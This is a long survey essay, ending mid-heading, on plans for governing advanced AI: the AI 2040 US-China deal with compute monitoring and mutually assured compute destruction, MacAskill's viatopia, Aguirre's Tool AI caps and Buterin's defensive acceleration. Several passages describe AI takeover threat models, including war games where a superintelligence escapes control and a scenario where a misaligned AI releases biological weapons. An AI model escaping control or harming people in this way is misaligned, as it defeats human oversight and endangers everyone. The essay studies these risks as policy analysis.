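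A company that has to publish its discoveries has less reason to pay for them, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* relies on this to slow research. The effect may be weaker than the plan assumes. In a discussion of the plan, a reader reports that co-author Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the slowing. Another reader points out that publication can't be reversed. If the deal fails after five years, governments can destroy the new chips, but the published research will still be widely known. This is why Kokotajlo wants most progress during the deal to come from more compute and little of it from better algorithms.

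### Mutually assured compute destruction

Writing out the plan year by year revealed a danger in building more compute. If the deal collapses, the world could be worse off than if the two countries had never signed it. Suppose they are a year away from superintelligence when they sign in 2029, and the deal collapses in 2033, when they have ten times as many chips. If the speed of research is proportional to compute, the remaining year shrinks to about five weeks.

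"AI 2040: Plan A" proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each country must be able to destroy the compute that the other has added since the deal. They could build chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival government. A cruder method, which is harder to hack, is to put the new data centres abroad. America might build in Mongolia, where China could easily seize the site, and China might build in Canada. The owners would presumably wreck their own chips before the enemy arrived. Seizing such a site would be much less likely to start a world war than a missile attack on data centres outside Washington.

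*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang wrote with Hendrycks and Schmidt in March 2025, described a forerunner of this idea called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project by hacking or, ultimately, bombing it, and this threat should deter every state from trying. The paper recommended clear escalation ladders, data centres far from cities, and transparency about what happens inside them to keep the stand-off stable. Unlike MAIM, which needs no treaty, Plan A makes the vulnerability part of a treaty and limits it to the new compute.

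The threat in both schemes is less credible than nuclear retaliation. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, whereas a country that destroys its rival's chips will lose its own, and by the mid-2030s most of its economy may run on them. The critic Tom Davidson therefore doubts that the threat would deter anyone. Kokotajlo replies that this loss is deliberate, because no country should destroy a rival's data centres over a dispute as small as a tariff. But he also describes how the threat could fail. In his scenario, a new American president likes AI, researchers have made some real progress on alignment, and companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. The other governments aren't convinced, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so they hope for the best instead of carrying out the threat.

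Carrying out the threat becomes more damaging every year as the economy comes to depend on AI. This gives both sides more reason to keep the deal, but it also makes a bold violation easier to get away with. Davidson would avoid the problem by building fewer chips and letting algorithms improve. Kokotajlo calls that very reasonable but replies that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also argues that new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than more copies of the current kind. And if a safe design turns out to need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one, a world with plenty of chips could still run it.

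### Growth caps and the citizen's dividend

Expert-level AI would make the economy grow faster than any country's ever has. The human population grows by about 1% a year, while the number of AI workers can grow as fast as factories can make chips and robots. Kokotajlo puts that rate at one or two doublings a year. Once AI workers outnumber people, output grows about as fast as the number of AI workers. In the scenario, growth reaches about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033.

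At such rates, small differences in growth between countries become dangerous. Alexander imagines that the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, so one multiplies by 2.5 each year and the other by 2. If they started out equal, the American economy would be (2.5/2)^10, or about 9.3, times as large after ten years. At growth rates of 5% and 3%, it would be only 21% larger.

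The governments in the scenario therefore limit economic growth to about one doubling a year. They cap the total number of chips and robots and let companies trade permits for them. They also confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all the parties can inspect. But if every economy doubles each year, a country with a tenth of America's output stays at a tenth, so poorer countries would need an exemption from the limit to catch up.

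Permit revenue funds a citizen's dividend, which starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, so most people live on the dividend. It grows 64-fold in two years, whereas an economy that doubles annually would grow fourfold in that time. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 340 million Americans would take $544 trillion, around 17 times what the country produces today. If output grew 85% in both 2032 and 2033 and then doubled twice, it would be about 14 times its 2031 level, so the dividend would take up most of it. "AI 2040: Plan A" ties the dividend to compute and adjusts the figures for a steep fall in prices, so the amounts are better read as a sign of great abundance than as a budget.

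Plan A is more generous to the rest of the world than the American taxes and wealth funds that Amodei and OpenAI have suggested, because other countries get a share in exchange for following the rules. But Alexander calls this a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, so people outside the two powers would have little leverage if the sharing stopped.

Kokotajlo similarly worries that governments will have less reason to care about their own citizens who contribute nothing to the economy or the army. A dividend doesn't change that. He hopes that AI advisers will help voters judge their leaders, and that voters will demand that politicians take lie-detector tests from trusted companies. He would rather allow lie detectors than ban them, because a state could secretly break a ban and use the devices on everyone else. These measures wouldn't restore citizens' power to strike, so voters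 would have to write their protections into law while they still had some leverage, probably before 2033.

### The other plans and the odds

Plan A is one of five options the authors give the president who takes office after the 2028 election.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D, for "default" or "do nothing" | Lets companies race to automate AI research and puts AI in charge of weapons and factories |
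| C, or "burn the lead" | Regulates AI, but only as much as its lead over China allows, which is a few months |
| B | Follows Plan C and also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage |
| A | Makes a verified deal with China and slows down for about a decade |
| S, or "shut it all down" | Stops the creation of new models but keeps the existing ones |

Amodei's pacing proposal is closest to Plan C, with chip controls to lengthen the lead. In AI 2040's short versions of Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. A government that hopes for a deal later therefore has to be ready to admit foreign inspectors to its own data centres.

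"AI 2040: Plan A" gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates that even then the chance of catastrophe would be about 15%, which he compares to Russian roulette (one in six). Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world gets the deal and survives it. He still recommends the plan because he thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under present conditions. If a deal cuts the risk from 50% to 15%, every ten percentage points added to the chance of a deal reduce the overall risk by 3.5 points. These are one forecaster's judgements, and someone who puts the present risk at 5% would see no gain from the deal.

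The team has also run about 100 war games with various players. The United States and China quite often agreed to shut down AI together, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. Players don't face the real consequences of their decisions, so this is weak evidence about how governments would act, but it does suggest that timing could be a bigger obstacle to a joint shutdown than willingness.

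### Whether governments could make the deal and run it

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan covers at length how governments would monitor and threaten one another's compute, but includes almost nothing about how they would make decisions. Kokotajlo answers, in effect, that they would bargain. Suppose a Chinese company develops models that keep learning on the job, which makes them much more capable but also breaks the usual alignment methods. Everyone would learn of this from the published logs. If the Chinese regulator did nothing, the Americans would complain, then perhaps threaten tariffs, and would threaten the chips only if they were terrified.

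This covers the extremes better than the middle. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about an improvement to its model while the American regulator's 200 staff are also handling complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time they reach the paper, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. The commenter doubts that such a system could do more than halve the speed of progress. Kokotajlo can't rule this out, as his biggest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous. The joint ceiling needs even more agreement, because someone has to measure capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still arguing about how to do that.

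Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan would fail in Washington. It attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions that American politicians are least likely to accept. A deal that kept America's lead intact would look to Beijing like containment. In reply to this sort of worry, Kokotajlo points out that the scenario guarantees America an advantage in compute, and he would let negotiators adjust the terms. Adjusting them helps only if some set of terms satisfies both sides, which is more likely if both governments fear losing control of AI than if each cares mainly about beating the other.

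Kokotajlo admits that China's leaders probably don't have that fear yet and think time is on their side. A commenter adds that "AI 2040" treats China as a single actor, though it distinguishes the American president from Congress and the companies. The deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer, but it might weaken the leaders who have to sign it. As evidence that governments can change quickly, Kokotajlo cites the Trump administration, which went from opposing AI regulation to stopping the deployment of one of Anthropic's models. That change was quick, but the administration gave up much less by making it than it would by opening American laboratories to China.

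The AI researcher Richard Ngo titled his critique of the scenario *Selective optimism*. The title fits because American wisdom is a hope while China's response is supposed to be a prediction, and a reader who finds the ending encouraging can't easily tell how much of the encouragement comes from each. Ngo also argues that domestic concerns may drive AI policy more than rivalry does. Kokotajlo largely agrees and now wishes he had written a story in which America regulates its own companies first and approaches China afterwards.

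He suggests, for example, that AI companies should limit research and training to 20% of their compute, down from perhaps half now, and use the rest to serve customers. He guesses this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. It would slow China too, since Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. This change improves the plan because the first step no longer depends on a foreign government.

### Faster algorithms, a full stop, or no hurry

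Chip controls are useless against a superintelligence that can run on modest hardware. One commenter expects researchers to discover and publish an algorithm for such a system, and favors punishing people who share this kind of work. Kokotajlo replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant notes that if only the US and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing.

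A reply in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden leaps made with far less compute than usual have been rare, and that there would be more cause for concern if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into such discoveries. It might do so from the mid-2030s, when billions of expert-level AI researchers would be at work. They would be assigned to alignment, but Plan A accepts that alignment research also produces some better algorithms. The past record is therefore reassuring about the early 2030s but much less so about later years.

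Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a complete stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so no country should build one. On that view, Plan A takes the world most of the way to the danger and then relies on regulators' judgement. Kokotajlo's team considers Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than theirs.

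They disagree with it mostly about how long a halt can last. Alexander notes that Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, that it expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt collapses after 50 years without having achieved anything, the race resumes.

One commenter proposes dismantling the factories that make advanced chips and the machines they depend on. Rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement wouldn't lead straight back to a race. Kokotajlo objects that a hidden project with 100,000 chips hardly matters in Plan A but could dominate a world that has given up advanced computing. The commenter thinks most chips fail after about five years and that a secret project couldn't replace them. If so, dismantling the factories is safer than Kokotajlo suggests. It would also mean giving up most of the growth and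 medicine that Plan A is meant to bring, perhaps for generations.

Kokotajlo offers three arguments to readers who see no need to hurry because they doubt that superintelligence is near. He cites METR's finding that the length of coding tasks AI agents can complete alone has grown exponentially for years. He also extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which is weaker evidence, since a company can earn a lot from a product that falls well short of AGI. His better argument is that sceptics have long predicted that deep learning would stall, but it has overcome each barrier they named within a couple of years.

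That record doesn't settle the date, but someone unsure about it can still support the cheap parts of the plan. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later hardware would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre. Halting training would be expensive, because share prices would probably crash when governments announced it. A government could buy the equipment now and delay the halt until the evidence was stronger, provided it had decided beforehand what evidence would be enough.

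| Milestone | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the main issue in an American election | 2028 | Stated |
| The United States and China sign a deal, declare their compute and halt new training | About 2029 | Stated |
| Monitoring equipment works in the declared data centres | 2030 or 2031 | Inferred |
| Both governments raise a shared ceiling on capability | From the early 2030s | Stated |
| The citizen's dividend begins | 2033 | Stated |
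| Capability stops rising at the level of top experts | Mid-2030s | Stated |
| Aligned AI takes final control of weapons | About 2040 | Stated |
| Superintelligence exists | 2040, or later if the AI systems need more time | Stated |
| Each government can locate all of its country's chips | Before the deal | Stated |
| Limits on automated AI research take effect | Before the end of 2028, on Kokotajlo's estimate | Inferred |
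| Citizens' political rights no longer depend on their work | Before most jobs disappear, probably by 2033 | Inferred |
| A measure of capability and a procedure for setting the ceiling | Before training resumes | Missing |
| A way to take control back after the handover | Before 2040 | Missing |

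## Viatopia: aiming for a good intermediate state

Plan A ends when superintelligence arrives and leaves open what people should do with it. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, thinks nobody is ready to answer that question. In January 2026, in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he proposed aiming for *viatopia*, a stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future". Nobody has to know yet what that future is. A teenager with no career in mind can still see that a good education will help, and MacAskill thinks a society can prepare in the same way.

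### Between utopia and the next urgent problem

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. The first, utopianism, means working out what an ideal society looks like and aiming directly for it. Its record is bad even apart from the atrocities people have committed in its name, because one generation's perfect society tends to look terrible to later ones. He expects a utopia designed today to look just as bad to people who know more. Cave's more cautious utopianism mostly escapes this objection.

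Protopianism, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, means solving the most urgent problem, then the next, without a picture of where society should end up. The philosopher Karl Popper earlier called this piecemeal engineering. MacAskill compares it to a hill-climbing algorithm, which only steps upwards and so can get stuck on a low hill. He thinks protopianism will fail when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, because a protopian can't rank them. For example, patients are dying now, so a government that deals with the most urgent problem first might speed up AI to find cures, even if slowing down were better in the long run.

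This is a little unfair to Popper, who favoured small steps because people can notice a mistake and reverse it. MacAskill wants to keep options open for much the same reason. They differ on whether small steps are enough, and MacAskill has the better case if AI makes some mistakes permanent before anyone notices them.

### What counts as a viatopia

In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of something better. The probabilities are the ones a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome is a society's whole history, so people who care how a good result came about can count that too.

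In the invented examples below, a best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0.

| Society | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective but at some risk | 60% chance of 90, 30% chance of 10, 10% chance of extinction | 57 | Yes |
| Safe but complacent | 95% chance of 40, 5% chance of extinction | 38 | No |
| Sure of a half-good future | 100% chance of 50 | 50 | Yes |
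| Gambling everything | 50% chance of 100, 50% chance of extinction | 50 | Yes |

The last two rows show that the definition is looser than the phrase "on track for a near-best future". MacAskill elsewhere defines a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the best feasible value. The third society has no chance of reaching that, and the fourth is as likely to die out as to succeed. For people who don't think value can be measured on such a scale, he offers a second definition, which requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The third and fourth societies both fail that test, so the second definition fits his idea better. It would also exclude the first society, because a 60% chance is not "very high".

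### Why survival isn't enough

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an earlier series of essays, makes the case for wanting more than safety. It treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. *Surviving* is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century, such as extinction or a permanent AI takeover. *Flourishing* is how good the future would be if humanity avoided one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

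He illustrates this with figures close to his own views, 80% for surviving and 10% for flourishing. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising flourishing to 100% instead would bring it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares a 20-point improvement in survival with a 90-point improvement in flourishing. Each percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as a point of survival. Even so, raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

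The result depends heavily on the starting figures. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of survival, and expects survivors to achieve 80% of what is possible, would get the opposite answer, because making survival certain would gain 40 points while perfecting the future would gain only 10.

MacAskill therefore needs a reason to expect so little from a civilisation that survives. He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target and that future people probably won't all aim at it. One of their arguments treats value as a product of several factors. If there are ten independent factors and a future scores 80% on each, it achieves 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the best possible value, compared with 80% if the factors add up instead. A rich, healthy civilisation that mistreats some of its members could therefore be nearly ideal or mostly a failure, depending on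 which rule is right, and nobody has shown that value multiplies.

MacAskill also points out that most people already want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but few work on making a good future better. A world that only just escapes disaster is also probably badly coordinated, so saving it may gain less than the average suggests. But he admits that nobody knows how easily people today can improve the distant future, so he ranks the two kinds of work as roughly equal in priority. This is a much weaker conclusion than the figure of 36 suggests.

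### Turning the conditions into observations

The definition relies on an observer with knowledge that no one has, so a planner needs something easier to check. MacAskill starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. A society has similar goods, which are useful whatever future its members prefer. MacAskill also lists conditions that would help a society steer towards good futures, and calls both lists provisional. The measures in the table are inferred from these conditions.

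| Condition | What an observer could look for | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Everyone has food, housing and medical care above a fixed standard | Yes |
| Scientific knowledge and technology | Independent teams can repeat important results and use them | Yes |
| Coordination that avoids war and wasteful competition | Rival powers keep verified agreements during a crisis | Partly; peace may be luck |
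| Gains from trade | People and states can make deals across borders and enforce them | Yes |
| Very low catastrophic risk | Defences pass tests, and independent estimates of the risk are low | No direct measure |
| Many possible futures stay open | Major decisions have expiry dates, and people have actually reversed some | Partly; nobody can list unknown options |
| People can and want to reflect on their values | They have time, education and access to opposing views, and they use them | Partly; a changed mind may be a manipulated one |
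| Better arguments win over time | Factual forecasts improve | Not for moral questions, which have no agreed answers |
| Decisions help people get what they value | People still endorse major decisions years later | Partly; people get used to what they have |
| Nobody can easily overturn these structures | Attempts to seize power or break the rules fail | Partly; untried attacks may succeed |

Catastrophic risk is the most serious gap. Three centuries without a catastrophe would only rule out, at 95% confidence, a risk above about 1% a year. At 1% a year, a society would have a 37% chance of lasting another century. Observers would therefore have to rely on evidence about particular dangers, such as whether defences stop an engineered pathogen in a trial.

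The table also contains a conflict, because a society that can reverse any decision can also reverse the rules that protect its options. It would need a few rules that are very hard to change and many that are easy to change, and people would have to agree on which rules belong in each group.

### Two candidates

One candidate for viatopia is the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe, then spend a stable period debating what a good life and a good society are before making irreversible choices. Torges (2026) recounts in *How long is the long reflection?* that MacAskill suggested in 2018 that 10 billion people might debate for 10,000 years, but by 2026 thought superintelligence could make the process much quicker. Torges's impression is that people in the field now take a length of weeks or months seriously.

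Torges thinks this confuses two kinds of reflection: learning and changing what one values. AI can greatly speed up learning, because it can find new evidence and arguments and people can defer to it on matters of fact. It can do less to speed up changes in values, because these come from experience and practice, which happen at a human pace. Suppose an AI simulates a man's future and tells him that after enough thought he would give up his desire for revenge. He would still want revenge after hearing this. He may also be right to doubt the simulation, since different ways of idealising a person could give different answers and nothing settles which one to trust.

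The argument is convincing for deep changes of character but less so for a constitution, because people with fixed values can still bargain over rules they can all accept. They might agree within a month on how to share out resources in space, but could take generations to decide what those resources are for.

The other candidate is the philosopher Robert Nozick's meta-utopia, in which many communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and no community can impose its ideal on another. Its value as a viatopia depends on how it develops. MacAskill's version assumes that free choice would lead the best societies to win out. But a community might also grow because it is addictive, has more children or advertises better. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this worry and the question of what leaving would mean for digital minds,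 or for travellers whose destination changes completely before they arrive.

Free exit also makes it harder to pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each of a million people values a dollar spent on ending poverty as much as a tenth of a cent spent on themselves. None of them would give alone. If they all give a dollar, each person loses $1 and gains what they value at $1,000, but anyone who drops out saves the dollar and loses only a tenth of a cent. Governments solve this problem with taxes, but in a meta-utopia people could move somewhere without taxes. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that better AI might not help, since people could alter their own values to avoid contributing. He thinks this is a reason to have an authority that can make binding rules. A pure meta-utopia may therefore fall well short of a near-best future.

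### One month at a time

MacAskill describes his most concrete route to viatopia in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*. He imagines a world government that can hold power for ten years and uses that time to secure another 20 years, then uses those 20 to secure 40, and so on without end. This process, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity", is dangerous, but he wants people to use the same process to gain time for reflection.

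As recursive self-improvement takes off, the country that leads in AI would pause frontier development for one month. Its leaders could then extend the pause by another month, and later by several, with help from better AI advisers than today's. Once aligned human-level AI exists, the leading country would also invite every other country to a constitutional convention. Delegates would have a month to decide issues such as what rights AI systems have and who may use resources in space. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate.

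A month is very little time for this. Delegates from 12 American states took nearly four months to write the US Constitution in 1787, and they had far more in common than the world's governments do. The temporary constitution is therefore the more realistic goal.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he opposed stopping new training runs at that point, because companies that were behind would catch up, leaving more developers at the frontier. He would slow development once AI is doing AI research, so that people could study the systems that come just before the most dangerous ones. He suggests that a panel of respected experts, including some sceptics, decide when to start by declaring that AI has crossed a red line. By September 2026 Amodei already thought recursive self-improvement was beginning, so the panel may be needed soon. If AI research becomes fully automated at the end of 2028, as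 Kokotajlo estimated, and governments need a year to prepare their response, the panel has to exist by the end of 2027.

How long a pause lasts depends on the length of each extension. If every renewal has a 90% chance of success, a pause renewed monthly has about a 31% chance of lasting a year and almost no chance of lasting ten. If each period is instead twice as long as the one before, starting from one month, the pause needs only six renewals to last more than ten years, and it has a 53% chance of doing so. But longer periods also make a mistaken pause, or a bad temporary constitution, harder to end. MacAskill's process would give its leaders more time to entrench themselves, which is the danger he began with.

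A country that pauses alone can also do so only for as long as its lead lasts, as in Amodei's plan. It therefore has to reach an agreement with its rivals in the first month, or the later extensions won't happen. A month could be long enough if negotiators had prepared the terms beforehand, but not if they start when the panel announces its decision.

MacAskill promised later essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill*, which lists his articles up to April 2026, has none with "viatopia" in the title after the January essay, but it includes pieces on a global convention, world government and an international AGI project. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast from October, he and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss using philanthropic money to pay for AI labour when progress is fastest. These proposals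 make the institutions more concrete but give no way to tell whether they have put society on track.

### Who keeps the options open

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a paradox in the long reflection. People are supposed to make themselves safe first and settle the biggest questions later. But reducing the risk to almost nothing probably requires large, irreversible decisions about world government, space and the use of AI, which are among the questions they meant to postpone.

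Temporary commitments, which MacAskill also recommends in *Better Futures*, solve part of this. A treaty or a claim to an asteroid can expire after 20 years. But nobody can recall a published model or a fleet of spacecraft that has left the solar system, and Plan A's transfer of nuclear weapons to an AI would be very hard to undo. A society that wants to keep its options needs a list of irreversible or nearly irreversible steps and a much higher standard for approving them. Sometimes refusing to take such a step will also be dangerous, and then no choice will preserve every option.

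The survey also raises the question of who would decide that reflection is finished. MacAskill's answer, in effect, is that nobody has to make one final decision, because leaders decide at the end of each period whether to continue. The problem then becomes choosing the voting rule. A single government can end a pause that needs unanimous renewal, or indefinitely prolong one that needs unanimous agreement to stop. A reader of MacAskill's January essay proposes a society that never settles on a final answer and stays open to better ones. Such a society would not need to end its reflection, but the delay would harm people who are waiting for a cure or for land of their own.

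Keeping options open also requires a body that can stop a company or an army from seizing permanent control, but a body that strong could seize control itself. Liberal states handle the same problem with courts, elections and limited terms. Those checks could weaken if, as Kokotajlo fears, governments stop needing their citizens' work. Putting an expiry date on the body's powers is useful only if someone else can force it to give them up.

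It also matters whose options the enforcer protects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND strategy for the United States called "Freedom of Action", which would spend money now to keep the country's choices open. The strategy aims to ensure human survival, but also to secure American geopolitical advantage. A country can keep its own options open by closing off those of other countries, so a viatopia for the whole world needs more than a national strategy of this kind.

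Another reader objects to the word "we" in MacAskill's essay, arguing that if people could discuss productively where to go, they would already have done so, and that even thoughtful people agree on very little. MacAskill can reply that viatopia requires agreement only on the conditions. People who disagree completely about religion often accept the same courts. But someone who is sure of the best future has little reason to keep other futures open. The engineer Eric Drexler's idea of Paretotopia, in which AI makes cooperation far more rewarding than conflict, gives such a person a reason to compromise if they want more resources. It gives no reason to a person who wants everyone else to live by the same rules, and viatopia would have to restrain that person without their consent.

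| Milestone | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An expert panel declares that AI has crossed a red line | When recursive self-improvement takes off | Stated |
| The leading country pauses frontier AI for a month and can extend the pause | At the same point | Stated, as an example |
| A global convention adopts a constitution, perhaps a temporary one | A month after it meets, once aligned human-level AI exists | Stated, as an example |
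| Catastrophic risk is very low and many futures remain open | Before society counts as a viatopia | Stated |
| The panel has members, and governments have prepared a response | End of 2027, if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 | Inferred |
| Rival countries join the pause | Before it uses up the leader's lead | Inferred |
| Steps that nobody can reverse need special approval | Before AI controls major weapons or large-scale space settlement begins | Inferred |
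| A rule for what happens when governments disagree about an extension | Before the first pause ends | Missing |
| An enforcer that others can remove | Before anyone gives it power over every country | Missing |
| A test of whether society is on track for a near-best future | Before people make permanent choices | Missing |

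## Tool AI, defensive technology and gradual change

MacAskill's viatopia may need a body strong enough to stop anyone from seizing control, but that body could itself become a threat. To avoid this problem, some writers propose not building the most dangerous systems, at least for now. Others propose spreading defences and the gains from cooperation so widely that no one could profit from a takeover.

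### Tools instead of agents

The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing tasks well). He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that match or exceed the best people in all three, because these could replace people entirely.

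Aguirre would not build that combination, but he would develop almost everything else. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. A chatbot that can answer expert questions on any subject lacks autonomy if it waits until someone asks. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI, and his limit resembles the one in Suleyman's humanist superintelligence. People could also combine tools into a larger system, as long as they could follow what each part was doing.

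Aguirre would start with liability, because legislators can clarify it before regulators have written detailed standards. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for harm it caused, even if the victim couldn't show that the developer did something wrong, as ordinary fault-based rules require. Victims could recover the full sum from any of the companies responsible, which would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer could avoid these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control.

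Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. A company worth $1 trillion loses no more by causing $50 trillion of damage than by causing $1 trillion. Aguirre therefore also proposes personal liability for executives, court orders to stop dangerous work, licences and hard caps on compute.

One cap would limit the total compute behind any AI output, including the model's training, to 10^27 operations. As of March 2025, no system had reached that total. A second cap would limit the rate to 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips by Aguirre's rough conversion. A training run at that rate would reach the first cap in just under four months.

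Security features in the chips would help enforce the caps. A chip could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. Regulators could also check its location by timing its replies. If a chip returns a signed message within a thousandth of a second, it can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

Like any fixed compute limit, the caps would weaken as training became more efficient. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the compute needed for the most capable models fell at the same rate, a cap would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years to stay equally strict. Under the proposals in the appendices to Keep the Future Human, an international agency could lower the cap, but regulators would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

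### What people would gain, and whether tools would stay tools

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping short of AGI. Some of the most useful scientific systems are small. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". The extra delay would be shorter for diseases where long trials are the main obstacle than for those whose causes are still unknown.

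Workers might do better with tools than with AGI. Aguirre cites economic models by Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI automates parts of jobs, then collapse once it replaces whole workers. Stopping before that point would also preserve some of the bargaining power that Kokotajlo expects citizens to lose. Aguirre still expects many people to lose their jobs over a period of years, so he favours some form of universal income or assets.

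Competition makes this position hard to hold. Byrnes, in *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, argues that people who let AI make fast decisions unsupervised will gain an advantage over people who don't and come to control more resources, so the typical level of supervision could rapidly fall to zero. Byrnes also notes that people tend to imagine close supervision when they think about safety and superhuman speed when they think about competition, but an AI can't work at superhuman speed if a person must understand every step. Aguirre accepts that developers may also find it technically easy to turn a very capable general model into an agent.

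Aguirre's answer is to make the rules binding on every competitor. That could work within a country, but between countries it requires an agreement that includes at least the United States and China and covers how armies and businesses use AI as well as how companies train it. Companies already sell agents, so governments would also have to restrict products people depend on, which is harder than keeping new ones off the market.

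A temporary limit would be easier to accept than a permanent one. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, interviewed experts for two scenarios, one about Tool AI and one about defensive technology, which the Future of Life Institute dates to August 2025. Nearly every expert preferred Tool AI for the near term, but they mostly saw it as an interim solution, according to a reply under the launch post. A commenter found only one supporter of a ban on AI agents among 39 people surveyed on the Effective Altruism Forum, though the question implied a permanent ban.

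Aguirre also leaves open building AGI later, after much better science and a worldwide discussion. His end state is therefore close to a viatopia in which today's institutions do most of the steering. The Foresight Institute turned key milestones into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which makes it easier to check whether the world is on either path.

### Accelerating defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would focus on making attacks fail. He set out his position in a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto (Fortune, 2023). In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technology in general, but especially the kinds that protect people. He distrusts plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained).

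Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies the idea to the AI 2027 scenario, in which a misaligned AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

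Buterin's estimates for biological defence are specific enough to work backwards from. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Buterin thinks cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immunity in the airways 1.5-fold, which multiply to an 18-fold cut. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so all three measures together would be roughly enough to stop it spreading.

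Even if the warnings and immune treatments work as well as Buterin hopes, stopping a disease that infects 15 people per case would require air measures in the places where 93% of transmission happens. At 50% coverage, each case would infect about two others and the outbreak would grow. With the same warnings and treatments, a disease that infects three people per case, like the original strain of COVID-19, would die out without any improvement in the air. A country could therefore install the warning system first and get substantial protection while it refitted its buildings. The system's detectors would have to recognise new pathogens, which ordinary PCR tests can't do because they search for known genetic sequences.

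Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in cybersecurity, because a developer can run the best bug-finding AI on its own code before release, leaving nothing for an attacker with the same AI to find. Old code is harder to protect, since attackers can search it as soon as they have the AI. Power grids, hospitals and pathogen detectors would need verified software and trustworthy hardware before attackers get that AI. These protections also have to be in place before people rely on the biological defences, because an attacker who can switch off the detectors can hide an outbreak.

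Buterin wants each person to have an AI that runs on their own device, acts in their interest and protects them from manipulation. It would not have to be as capable as the persuader to spot a trick. It would take a long time for everyone to have one, so he suggests that the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the important decisions get one first. They would need it before they decide how much power to give the leading AI.

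### When the defenders' AI is also misaligned

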